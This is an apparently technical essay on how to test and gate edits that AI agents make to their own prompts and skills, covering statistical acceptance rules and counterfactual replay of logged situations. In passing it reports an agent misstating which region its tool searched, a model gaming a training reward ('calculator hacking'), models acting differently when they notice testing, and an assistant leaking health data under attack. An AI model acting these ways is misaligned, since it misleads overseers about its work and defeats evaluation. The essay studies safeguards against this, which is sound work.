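A behavioral diff can leave a reviewer with dozens of changes to weigh. When an agent edits its own prompts and skills many times a day, a program often decides instead. It runs a regression suite after each edit and accepts or rejects the edit based on the results. This is difficult mostly because chance affects the results.

### What goes into a suite

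A suite needs at least four kinds of tasks:

- core tasks, which are the jobs that users ask for most often;
- past failures, so that an edit can't quietly bring back a fault that somebody already fixed;
- prohibitions, which tempt the agent to do something it must never do, such as forwarding a password;
- tasks that have nothing to do with the edit, since an edit can break those too.

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists six risks for software in regulated fields such as medical research, with a kind of test for each. For example, questions with known answers test for factual errors, and a collection of hostile prompts tests for misuse. Zhou also recommends testing whether an assistant stays within its job. An assistant that explains how to configure a clinical trial should decline to recommend a treatment, even if its recommendation would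 be correct. The list is a sensible starting point because it draws on earlier research and experience with one product, but nobody has shown that its tests catch more faults than another set would.

A team can set a separate rule for each kind of task, because a single average over the whole suite would let ten better emails outweigh one leaked password. Any confirmed violation of a prohibition blocks the edit, and a past failure has to stay fixed in several runs. On the remaining tasks, the gains have to outweigh the regressions by more than chance would explain.

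### Twelve gains and eight regressions

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks under the old and the new text, with 12 gains and 8 regressions. The score rises by four points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, ignores the 80 tasks whose result stayed the same, because they give no evidence about which text is better. If the edit made no difference overall, each of the other 20 tasks would be as likely to be a gain as a regression, like the toss of a coin. The chance of at least 12 heads in 20 tosses is

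Σ C(20, *k*) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.25, for *k* from 12 to 20.

Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.50, so a useless edit would produce a difference of four points or more, in either direction, about half the time. With 12 gains and only 2 regressions, the p-value would be 0.013. Tank and Nama used this kind of paired test for their skill libraries. As with those libraries, all eight regressions could still be real even if the p-value is high.

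### How many tasks a suite needs

The number of tasks needed to detect a change in the score is roughly

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × *f* / *d*²,

where *f* is the share of tasks whose result flips and *d* is the net change. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. If 10% of results flip and the true fall is three points, a team needs about 870 tasks. It would expect about 57 regressions and 30 gains among them. If 20% of results flip, it needs twice as many tasks.

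With 100 tasks, the same drop would be statistically significant less than one time in six, so a suite of that size would usually pass an edit as harmful as Claude Code's length limit.

After *n* runs without a prohibited act, the rate of that act could still be as high as 3/*n*, so zero harmful acts in 100 runs leave room for a rate near 3%. *Safe Personal RSI* (Kicker Research Team, 2026) gives an example from tests of a personal health assistant. One version had no flagged violations in 140 runs under attack, and the 95% interval for its violation rate runs from 0 to 2.7%. But the 140 runs come from 28 attacks, each repeated five times. If the five runs of each attack all turned out alike, there would be only 28 independent observations, and the rate could be as high as 10%.

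### Twenty useless edits

The more edits an agent proposes, the more likely a useless one is to pass by chance. If it proposes 20 useless edits and a program tests each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, as it was for 20 evaluations of one harmless line.

Many systems use a greedy rule instead of a significance test, keeping any edit that raises the score. If ten results flip at random, gains outnumber regressions 38% of the time, so the greedy rule would accept seven or eight of the 20 useless edits.

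*RewardHarness* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule on about 30 examples to revise a library of skills and tools for judging edited images. It accepted 8.1% of proposed changes to skills and 41.4% of proposed changes to tools. Zhang, Wei and colleagues think tools are easier to change without causing regressions. That may be right, but a single extra correct answer is enough for an edit to be accepted, so many of the accepted tool edits could have passed by luck. The final library did improve accuracy on separate benchmarks, so a greedy rule can work when some of the proposed edits are good.

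### PACE: betting on the edit

ZayxShawn proposes PACE as a remedy for agents that accept too many lucky edits. It treats each comparison between the old and new text as a betting game. The gate, the program that accepts or rejects edits, starts with a stake of 1 and tries both texts on one problem at a time. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 if only the new text succeeds, multiplies it by 0.5 if only the old text succeeds, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. It accepts the edit as soon as the stake reaches 20, and rejects it if the problems run out first.

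If gains and regressions are equally likely, the average multiplier is 1, so someone who stops betting when the stake reaches 20 can't finish with more than 1 on average. The chance of reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. This is a case of Ville's inequality, and it limits the chance of accepting a useless edit to 5%. The limit holds even though the gate checks the stake after every problem, which is why statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. Checking an ordinary test after every problem and stopping at the first significant result would accept far more than 5% of useless edits.

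Eight gains in a row raise the stake to 25.6, which is enough to accept the edit. With 12 gains and 8 regressions, the stake ends at 1.5¹² × 0.5⁸, or about 0.51, so the gate rejects it unless most of the gains came early.

ZayxShawn tested PACE against a greedy rule on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The models solved school arithmetic problems while another model proposed edits to their system prompt. Each decision to accept or reject an edit used 40 problems. An acceptance counted as false if accuracy on a separate set of 120 problems stayed the same or fell.

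In one experiment, the original prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it produced a large, real improvement. In another, no large improvement was available, and the model's answers varied from run to run.

| Experiment | Model size | Greedy: accepted per run | Greedy: false | PACE: accepted per run | PACE: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 | 0% |
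| Harmful instruction | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 | 0% |
| No large gain available | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 | 33% |
| No large gain available | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 | 33% |
| No large gain available | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 | none accepted |

The 33% figures look worse than they are because each reflects only one accepted edit, which is what an average of 0.3 over three runs means. In both cases, the accepted edit was apparently false.

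The greedy rule's extra edits did less damage than one would expect from how many there were. The smallest model's score fell by 4.9 points, but the largest model's didn't fall on average, even though none of its accepted edits was a real improvement. The clearest harm is that the prompt keeps changing for no reason. Like PACE, a simpler paired test on a fixed number of problems accepted only the real improvement when the harmful instruction was present, so much of the benefit comes from comparing results problem by problem. PACE needed about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy rule in that experiment, because it could stop early.

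When the harmful instruction was milder, PACE missed some real improvement. Removing that instruction added about 18 points. PACE gained 14 of these on average, while the greedy rule gained all 18, though 17% of the edits the greedy rule accepted were harmful.

### SAGE: making regressions cost more

Users already rely on the tasks that work, so a regression can matter more than a gain. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives regressions a weight λ of at least 1, so an edit with *w* gains and *l* regressions scores *w* − λ*l*. With λ = 2, the edit with 12 gains and 8 regressions scores 12 − 2 × 8 = −4, and the gate rejects it at once.

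A positive weighted result isn't enough either. If *q* is the probability that a changed task is a gain, an edit is worth accepting only if

*q* > λ / (1 + λ).

An edit breaks even when gains make up half of the changed tasks at λ = 1, or two thirds at λ = 2. With λ = 1, the test is a one-sided McNemar test. The gate accepts an edit only if results this good would be unlikely at the break-even point. It also limits the share of previously solved tasks that an edit may break.

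Wang, Xia and colleagues compared this gate with a greedy one on five benchmarks and four recent open models, using the same program to propose edits to the agent's skill. With the greedy gate, accepted edits to DeepSeek-V4's skill broke 42.8% of the tasks it had previously solved on OfficeQA and 36.5% on LiveMath. With SAGE, both rates fell to zero. SAGE's final scores were higher than the greedy gate's in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing results task by task accounted for 6.2 of those points, and the statistical test added the other 2.5.

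These results are hard to interpret, partly because the paper doesn't report how many edits SAGE accepted or how the original skill scored. A gate that never accepts an edit also has a regression rate of zero, so some of the 8.7 points could come from leaving a good skill alone. If the regression rates come from the same tasks the gate used to judge edits, they are low partly because the gate selected edits with few regressions on those tasks. The paper also omits the values of λ and the other settings, and gives no repeated runs or confidence intervals.

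### What a strict rule costs

The next table shows how many gains an edit needs under each rule, given its number of regressions. It uses a 5% level and leaves out SAGE's cap on broken tasks. PACE may accept sooner if the gains come first.

| Regressions | Greedy rule | SAGE with λ = 1 | SAGE with λ = 2 | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 13 |
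| 8 | 9 | 18 | 32 | 22 |

Neither paper counts the good edits that its gate rejects, but a calculation gives some idea. Suppose an edit changes the result of 15 tasks out of 100. If the edit is useless, each change is equally likely to be a gain or a regression. If it is good, gains are twice as likely as regressions, so the score rises by five points on average.

| Rule | Accepts the useless edit | Accepts the good edit |
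|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 50% | 91% |
| SAGE with λ = 1 | 1.8% | 21% |
| SAGE with λ = 2 | less than 0.1% | 1.9% |
| PACE | 1.4% | 15% |

The strict rules reject between 79% and 98% of good edits here. With λ = 2 this is intentional, because an edit with two gains for every regression only breaks even. The other strict rules reject good edits mainly because the suite is small. On a suite of 400 tasks with 60 changed results, SAGE with λ = 1 would accept the good edit about 80% of the time.

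Adding tasks doesn't always help PACE recognize an improvement. A regression shrinks the stake by a larger factor than a gain grows it, so the stake grows in the long run only if gains make up more than 63% of the changed results. An edit with three gains for every two regressions is an improvement, but PACE would reject it more than half the time, however large the suite. Smaller bets would solve this, but PACE would then take longer to confirm obvious improvements.

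#### Guarantees for a whole run

PACE and SAGE both limit the error for one edit at a time. If each edit is tested at the 5% level, twenty useless edits could still give up to a 64% chance of at least one false acceptance. ZayxShawn and Wang, Xia and colleagues acknowledge this problem in general terms. If the team knows in advance that there will be 20 edits, it can test each at the 0.25% level to keep the overall chance to at most 5%. PACE would then need its stake to reach 400, which would take 15 gains in a row.

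Cai and colleagues prove a guarantee for a whole series of edits. Their "Two-Gate" rule requires enough improvement on tasks the agent was failing and limits the average change, up or down, on tasks it was passing. The improvement must exceed the possible loss plus the measurement error. If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to at most 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that the total improvement is at least the sum of the improvements guaranteed at each step.

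The rule requires fresh reference data after each accepted edit, and it can't confirm further improvement once the agent's score is high enough. Suppose an agent passes 95% of its tasks, the rule allows an average change of five points on those tasks, and measurement error adds three points. The rule then can't confirm improvement once the agent's score exceeds about 92%, even if an edit does no harm. Cai and colleagues also give a version that measures each edit's losses. It can confirm improvements above this limit, but may need many more tests as the remaining gains shrink.

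#### An argument for being less strict

Some systems make progress with edits that would fail all of these tests. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, analyzed public logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites the code of its own coding agents and keeps an archive of earlier versions. A typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6, which would give a p-value of 0.50 in a one-sided McNemar test.

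Yet the best agent in the archive eventually solved half the benchmark. In a comparison run without the archive, where every working edit replaced the previous version, the best score was 23%. Rong He simulated edits that made no difference on average, and found that choosing among versions by score was enough to produce a similar rise. The simulation's settings came from the same logs, so it shows that selection could explain the progress but doesn't prove that it did.

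This is a good reason to explore weak edits in an archive, but a weaker one to install them in the only copy of an agent that people use, because a bad edit there replaces a working version.

### Fixing one failure and breaking other answers

Rong He also tested what happens when a model revises its instructions after seeing one of its failures. In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B answered 180 reasoning questions, then rewrote the instructions after seeing one question it had answered incorrectly, along with the correct answer.

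When the original instructions were sound, the rewrite repaired the failure it was based on 52% of the time, compared with 27% for other failures. But the overall score fell by 19 points on average, and only 4 of 27 rewrites improved it. Rerunning only the failed question would not have revealed this loss. More than half of the newly wrong answers failed because they ran past the length limit, used another format or left out the final answer line, often after the model had rewritten the instruction about length and format. With more lenient scoring and a higher length limit, the average loss was about 10 points.

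Rewrites helped more when Rong He had planted faulty rules in the instructions. Of 28 rewrites, 21 raised the score, and the average change across all 28 was a gain of 5.4 points. One planted rule told the model to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, and the model usually identified it as a problem. Another told it to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the scorer expected "5". In half of those cases, the model wrongly concluded that it hadn't followed the rule. None of the 12 rewrites fixed this fault, and two stated the rule more firmly.

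A second experiment used Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, another small model, and prevented the editor from changing the format instruction. The only remaining planted fault was the rounding rule, which cut Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic from 90% to 10% and Phi's from 57% to 13%. The editor received either the target failure, another failure from the same category of questions, or a failure from a different category. It could rewrite either all the instructions or only one part.

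Showing Qwen the target failure, rather than another failure from the same category, made a repair 20 points more likely (95% interval 8.5 to 31.8). For Phi, the difference was 6.7 points and could be due to chance. But repairing the target didn't reliably improve results on 240 new questions. Qwen's edits gained 2.2 to 4.4 points on those questions when the instructions contained the rounding rule, but lost 0.2 to 1.0 points when the instructions were sound.

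#### Edits that change only whitespace

As a control, Rong He made ten whitespace-only variants of each set of instructions. These edits changed the net score on the 240 questions by −0.4 to +1.7 points for Qwen and by −1.7 to +4.2 points (ten questions) for Phi.

Run-to-run variation explains very little of this. The models always output the most probable next token, and repeating identical prompts changed whether the answer was right on only 2 of 180 questions. A team that measured noise only by rerunning the old text would find almost none, and could then mistake the effect of a few spaces for an improvement.

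A significance test doesn't remove this problem when a team tries many versions. If Phi's ten-question rise came from 20 gains and 10 regressions, a one-sided McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Each model had 20 whitespace variants, so chance alone would produce about one result like this. The control gives a useful minimum for judging edits, since a two-point gain on Phi is no better than the gain from adding blank spaces.

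### Searching for a counterexample

Randomly chosen tasks are a poor way to find rare violations, so the Kicker Research Team searches for situations in which the new instructions fail. Its procedure works in five steps:

1. Run the old and the new instructions on test cases, some with added urgency or false claims of authority.
2. Repeat each failure to confirm that it wasn't a single unlucky run.
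3. Undo parts of the edit temporarily to find out which part causes the failure.
4. Repair the instructions, at most twice.
5. Test the result for safety and usefulness, and keep the old instructions if it doesn't pass.

In one case, the assistant receives a message saying that the owner must forward a medical visit summary to get a reimbursement. With the unrepaired edit, the assistant drafted a message containing private health information in two of three runs. After the repair, it summarized the request and asked the owner first in all three.

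To pass the final step, a version must complete every run and be about as useful as the old version. Its violation rate in its worst category must be at most 10% and no higher than the old version's worst. If the search confirms a failure on a case marked as unauthorized disclosure, the gate rejects the edit, even if a repair succeeds or the average result is good.

The team tried two risky edits on three models, and the procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts, 12 for safety and 8 for usefulness. All 20 attempts to repair an edit with prepared clauses failed. Keeping the old instructions clearly helped Qwen3-14B, which had 21 violations in 140 attacks before the edits, 39 after one edit and 55 after the other. But the high rejection rate doesn't show how the procedure would handle good edits, because the team chose edits that were likely to fail.

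In a separate test, a language model wrote the repair for GPT-5.6 Luna. Violations fell from 9 in 84 attacks to none, and the assistant safely completed all 87 tasks, up from 78. One broad, hand-written rule about authority did just as well. A clear rule may be enough for a known danger, while the search is more useful for finding dangers that whoever wrote the edit overlooked. The team acknowledges that its gate gives no statistical guarantee of safety.

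### Choosing which tests to rerun

A suite large enough to detect small regressions is expensive to rerun several times a day. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find the tests that an edit is most likely to break. It divides a suite of programming tasks into groups, called slices, in which the agent behaves similarly and either mostly succeeds or mostly fails. After a change, the agent runs a few tasks from every slice. A model trained on earlier logs then estimates from the agent's behavior which slices have become more likely to fail, and the team runs the tasks in those slices first.

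The estimate uses signs such as how the agent moves between the stages of exploring, editing and testing code. An agent that stays in one stage or keeps jumping back and forth may be stuck. These signs can reveal a problem before the number of failed tasks does.

Suppose a suite has 1,000 tasks in 50 slices of 20. Running two tasks from each slice takes 100 runs, and completing the five most suspicious slices takes 90 more. The team avoids about four fifths of the runs but might miss a regression in the other 45 slices.

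Muse and colleagues found that their order located regressions better than a random one. Random order is a weak baseline, since a team could also start with the tasks that broke most often in the past. The method also picks slices that are likely to regress, so their results give a distorted estimate of the net change. A team that needs an unbiased estimate should add a random sample, and it should run the tests for prohibitions every time.

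### Overfitting to a reused suite

A suite becomes less informative as it guides more edits. If an agent tries 20 useless edits on 100 tasks, and ten results flip at random each time, the best edit will appear to raise the score by about six points on average. The gain disappears on new tasks. An editor that can read the failed tasks makes this worse, because it can write rules that fit those tasks and little else.

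ZayxShawn explains why the usual remedies are hard to apply. A larger suite has less noise, but a long enough series of edits will still overfit to the suite. Correcting for the number of tests requires knowing that number in advance. New tasks solve the problem, but someone has to collect them and check that the reference answers are correct.

A practical compromise is to divide the tasks into three sets, as Rong He did in the second experiment. The editor sees failures from the first set, scores on the second determine which edits to keep, and scores on the third measure the final result. Qwen revised sound instructions in eight steps and kept every version whose score on the second set didn't fall. The accepted edits brought no clear improvement, as average accuracy on the third set changed by less than one point.

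The third set is useful only if its results don't affect which edits are accepted. Cai and colleagues describe Self-Harness, a system that adopts an edit if the score rises on either a development set or a held-out set and falls on neither. This protects against edits that help only the development tasks, but after many decisions the held-out set has also influenced the agent's text. A team with such a rule needs another set that neither the editor nor the acceptance rule uses, and has to replace that set's tasks once their results start to influence further edits.

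## Replaying recorded situations under the edited text

A regression suite tests an edit on tasks chosen in advance. An agent in daily use also leaves logs of real situations, including some that nobody would have thought to test. In counterfactual replay, a team takes one of these situations and finds out what the agent would have done with the new text. xAI did something similar after it deleted Grok's old instructions, testing the bot on simulations of the threads that had triggered its misbehavior.

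### Three forms of replay

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes an agent that investigates outages. In the paper's example, clients can't connect to a database. The agent finds that one of three nodes has stopped accepting connections, changes its plan, and traces the fault to a lack of memory. The agent's owners can replay the investigation in three ways to see whether a new prompt would have changed it.

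The owners can rerun a whole task from the logs, starting with the original ticket, which amounts to a behavioral diff on that task. The agent makes every decision again, so the owners see the full effect of the new prompt. But the agent may check something else first and never reach the moment the owners care about.

A team can resample a single decision. The model receives the recorded history up to the discovery of the faulty node, with the new prompt replacing the old one, and writes only the next step. This takes one model call and doesn't touch the database. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used this method at OpenAI to forecast the behavior of new models. They cut real ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. When the real frequency of a kind of misbehavior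 later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. Predicting the frequencies themselves was harder, and for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better overall than assuming nothing would change. Williams and colleagues replaced the model rather than the text, but a team can test a new prompt the same way.

Finally, the owners can restore the situation at the moment of the discovery, including the systems the agent was working on, and let the agent continue from there. They can then see what follows from a changed decision, which they can't see by resampling a single step. But they need a copy of those systems as they were at the time.

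In the last two forms, the team estimates

effect = P(action | history, new text) − P(action | history, old text),

where the history is the same on both sides. Both probabilities are unknown, and the log contains only one run under the old text.

### Ten replays of each text

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent answers customers of an online shop, and somebody adds a line to its refund skill:

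```diff
+ Look up missing order details before asking the customer for them.
```

The team picks two recorded cases. In case A, a customer wanted a refund but gave no order number, and the agent asked for it. In case B, a customer gave two order numbers, and the agent asked which one the customer meant. The team resamples each decision ten times with the old skill and ten times with the new one, and counts how often the agent's action differs from the recorded one.

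| Recorded case | Departures with the old skill | Departures with the new skill |
|---|---|---|
| A: no order number | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| B: two order numbers | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In case A, the estimated effect is 60 percentage points. If the edit made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur only about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test, which compares two such counts). In case B, the agent departs from the record just as often under the new skill, but almost as often under the old one, so there is no evidence that the edit changed anything.

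A single replay with the new skill could easily have misled the team. If the rates in the table are accurate, the agent had a 30% chance of repeating its recorded action in case A, which would have made the edit seem to have no effect. In case B, it had a 70% chance of taking a different action from the recorded one, which would have made the edit seem to work.

The problem is worse with recorded failures, because people choose them for replay when something has gone wrong. Suppose the old skill leads the agent to refund the wrong order in one out of ten attempts, and the log contains one of those failures. A useless edit would then appear to fix the fault in 90% of single replays.

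*AGORA* (2026), a method for shortening an agent's history, avoids this mistake. To find out whether a past step matters to the current decision, it queries the model four times with the step in the history and four times without it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that one sample of a model's written reasoning can't show what a passage causes, so they keep the text up to that point and resample what follows.

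Ten replays can reveal only a large effect. To distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 20%, the team would need about 200 replays with each text, and those would cover only one case. The team would usually learn more by using the same 400 runs to replay 40 cases five times with each text.

A response that differs from the recorded one isn't necessarily better either. The team still has to read the seven new responses in case A, because the agent might have looked up another customer's order.

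#### Checking the replay itself

Replays with the old text also show whether the replay setup is realistic. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with what it had done in deployment. The model and the kind of conversation were the same, so any large difference had to come from the setup.

This caused most of their largest errors. They predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. With a perfect setup, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A team testing a prompt can make the same comparison by replaying many cases under the old prompt. If it behaves differently in replay than it did in production, a forecast for the new prompt is likely to be wrong as well.

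#### Reusing the same random numbers

"What would the agent have done?" can also be a stricter question about what it would have done in that same run, with the same random draws. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) answers this by storing the random numbers used to choose each token. The sampler draws a random number for every candidate token, adds it to the candidate's log probability, and picks the candidate with the highest total.

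Suppose the old text gives "ask" a probability of 0.9 and "search" 0.1, and their random numbers are 0.4 and 1.2. Adding each random number to the natural log of its action's probability gives totals of about 0.3 for "ask" and −1.1 for "search". The agent takes the action with the higher total, so it asks. If the new text changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, the same random numbers give totals of about −0.8 and 0.8, and the agent searches. With unchanged text, the replay would repeat the recorded run, so any difference must come from the edit.

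This keeps differences in random draws from affecting the comparison, but one such pair covers only one draw. The team also needs control over the model's sampler, which it may not have if another company runs the model. The method also has to infer chance events in the environment from the record, because nobody stored them.

### How EviSkill tests an edit

EviSkill, the system that Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EVISKILL*, describe, revises a skill over four rounds and uses replay to decide which edits to keep. In each round, it works as follows:

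1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks with the current skill. A language model reads the trajectories and writes evidence cards. Each card contains a proposed correction and the task and step numbers of the stretches that support it.
2. An editor, also a language model, turns related cards into edits. Each edit keeps a link to its cards.
3. For up to three of the linked stretches, the system repeats the recorded actions that came before. This rebuilds the state of the environment and the agent's history without any new decisions by the agent.
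4. The agent then carries out the stretch itself with the edited skill, and may act differently from the record.
5. Another model compares the recorded stretch with the new one. It accepts the edit, rejects it, or sends it back for one revision and another replay.
6. The editor combines the accepted edits into one revision of the skill, which must score higher than the last validated skill on a separate set of tasks.

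One of the household tasks was to clean a fork and put it on a countertop. In the recorded stretch, the agent kept searching cabinets and drawers and overlooked a fork on a countertop. The edit was an instruction to check open surfaces before distant cabinets. In the replay, the agent went to the countertop, found the fork and finished the task, so the system accepted the edit.

In another task, the agent had to compare three animals but examined only two before choosing. The edit told it to examine all of them. In the replay it examined only one and made the same choice, so the system rejected the edit.

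Running only the relevant stretches reduced the agents' steps in the checks before validation to 18,007, compared with 53,242 in the full trajectories.

#### Edits from a failed revision

When a revision fails validation, some of its edits may still be good, so EviSkill uses replay a second time. It applies edits from the failed revision one at a time to the last validated skill and reruns their stretches. In the next round of training, the agent uses the edits that passed, but they enter the final skill only if a later revision passes validation.

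Across all runs, failed revisions contained 155 edits. The system replayed 128 of them and kept 96, of which 70 later entered a validated skill. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that rejecting a whole revision can waste useful edits. But a revision that passes includes the edits kept from earlier rounds as well as new ones, so some of the 70 may have contributed nothing.

#### Results with and without replay

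Zhou and colleagues tested EviSkill with six models on three benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), AppWorld (tasks that use the programming interfaces of simulated apps) and ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments). EviSkill had the best score or tied for it in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, it scored 17.9 points higher than the same agent without a skill. It also scored an average of about 10 points higher than the skill that a model had written before the first round, which is the more relevant comparison.

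They also ran the system without the replay check before validation. The table shows how many points this cost, averaged over three models in each column:

| Benchmark | GPT models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| AppWorld | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 2.9 | 0.5 |

The average loss is 2.6 points, so most of the improvement over the initial skill doesn't depend on this check. Scores fell in all six cells, which is fairly good evidence that replay helps. The individual figures are less certain, and the smallest drop is only three tasks out of 633.

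Replay also changed many decisions. The share of edits that did not pass their first replay ranged from 21% on ALFWorld to 43% on ScienceWorld, even though every edit came from evidence in the agent's own runs. Of the 71 edits that the system sent back for revision, 63 passed on the second attempt.

#### The missing control

Zhou and colleagues compare each new stretch with the recorded one rather than with fresh runs under the old skill. Their agents sample with some randomness (a temperature of 0.7), so the agent in the first example might have found the fork on a second attempt without any edit. The edit about comparing animals may also have been better than it looked, since a rule that the agent follows half the time would fail a single replay half the time.

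The model that judges the replay also reads the edit and the reasons for it, which may bias its judgment toward finding an improvement. Validation on separate tasks catches some of these mistakes, but EviSkill applies a greedy rule to only 48 or 57 such tasks, so chance can also affect the validation result.

A control would roughly double the number of replayed steps. EviSkill runs only about a third of the steps in each trajectory, so the total would still be less than one full rerun.

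### Testing a different action or a smaller team

Replay can also test changes to an agent's actions, as *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) does. After an action fails, the system proposes up to four small changes to it and tries each from a copy of the same state. A program such as a test suite or a proof checker scores the results from 0 to 1, and the system stores a correction if it raises the score by more than 0.05.

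For example, a user asks for people aged at least 18, and the agent writes a database query with `age > 18`. The system tries `age >= 18` on the same database, confirms that the result is right, and stores the correction with a note that it applies to requests with wording such as "at least". One trial is usually enough here, because the same query on the same data gives the same result. A team testing a line in a skill needs many trials, because the model may respond to the same line differently each time.

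On 12 benchmarks, the stored corrections raised the scores of two kinds of agent by an average of 12.6 points. In a comparison across four fields, the full method raised one agent's score by 18.5 points and the other's by 8.2, while storing untested corrections raised them by only 5.2 and 2.1. This is good evidence for testing a correction before storing it.

But a correction that works in one state can do harm in another. When Pu and colleagues gave the agents tested corrections meant for other decisions, scores fell by about one point. They also tried tasks that resembled the original ones but required a different action, such as a request for people "strictly above" 18. When they removed the notes on where each correction applies, the share of harmful uses rose from 11.8% to 34.2%. So a skill edit that passes its replays still needs testing on other tasks.

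In *CoEvolve* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one model divides each task among several agents called executors. After a failure, the system keeps the run up to a chosen point, removes one executor, and lets the rest continue. If the new ending is better, the system looks for where the two runs began to differ in quality and uses what it finds to revise the team's skills and memories.

Without these branched runs, success on ALFWorld fell from 79.9% to 67.9%, a drop of 16 tasks out of 134, and the score on WebShop, a simulated online store, fell from 70.7 to 57.7. The branched runs therefore contain useful information, but they don't establish that the missing executor caused the failure, because Shi and colleagues compare each branched run with the failed original and not with a second attempt by the full team.

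### Where the record stops applying

#### A history from the old text

When a team resamples a decision in the middle of a task, the agent took all the earlier steps under the old text. The new text might have led it to an entirely different situation. The history may also contain several places where the agent broke the new rule, and since models tend to continue patterns in their context, the replay may underestimate the edit's effect.

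The size of this error probably depends on how much of the history the agent wrote. Williams and colleagues found that it contributed less to their largest errors than the replay setup did, but they studied ordinary chats. An agent may have dozens of its own steps in its context, though in EviSkill it sees only the last eight. Macar and colleagues found a related problem when they edited a model's reasoning by hand. Their edits had small and unstable effects compared with passages the model had produced itself. A team can reduce this error by starting the replay before the earliest decision the edit could affect.

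#### Tool results that no longer fit

Once the agent acts differently, the record may not contain the result of its new action. In case A of the refund example, the log holds the customer's answer to a question about the order number. With the new skill, the agent searches for the order instead, and the log has no search result to give it.

*Tokengeist* (2026) gives an idea of how often this happens. To trace which earlier text influenced each turn of a conversation, it copies the user's messages and the tool results from the record and has a model rewrite the agent's turns. In 16% to 20% of those turns, the model kept producing a different kind of turn from the recorded one, typically a tool call where the recorded agent had asked the user for missing information. The researchers then added an instruction that forced the recorded kind. This keeps the conversation consistent with the record,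 but in a test of an edit it would prevent the change in behavior that the test is meant to detect.

One alternative is to prepare the tool results in advance. *PRISM* (2026), a system for improving the prompts of customer service bots, replays a customer's lines under a revised prompt and answers tool calls with mock responses. This works well for checking whether the bot calls the right tool, but less well for checking what happens after the call, because a mock response may not match the new request and the customer's next line may answer a question the bot no longer asks.

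A team can also stop at the first departure and judge only that decision, or continue with a working copy of the tool. The copy gives the most realistic results, but building it can take a lot of work.

#### Outside systems and real side effects

EviSkill's benchmarks are simulations that restart from the same state every time. Real systems often can't do this. The database in the outage example has since recovered, and a search engine returns different pages than it did last month. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a state they can copy or reset and a program to check the outcome.

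A replayed agent also must not send real emails or pay real refunds. Vispute and Kadam propose replaying with recorded tool outputs and no access to live systems, which prevents this but brings back the problem of missing results. If the team uses working tools, the harness should redirect every write to a copy. Instructing the agent not to send anything is a poor substitute because it changes the text under test. It may also reveal the test to the model, and models sometimes behave differently when they notice they are being tested.

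The team also needs an accurate record. In one case that Vispute and Kadam describe, an agent reported that it had searched the Montreal region when its tool call had gone to Ashburn. Their remedy is to log tool calls outside the agent, where it can't alter them.

#### Situations that don't exist yet

A log doesn't contain the situations that only the new behavior will create. Once the shop's agent looks up orders itself, customers may stop including order numbers. The agent will then more often look up customers who share an email address with someone else, and may refund the wrong person. The recorded cases would not show this, because the old agent asked for the order number.

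Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a single resampled reply can miss how users and a model adapt to each other. In early experiments, though, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. After each release, they repeat the measurements on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast. The shop could do the same by first using the new skill with a small share of customers and checking every refund that follows a search.
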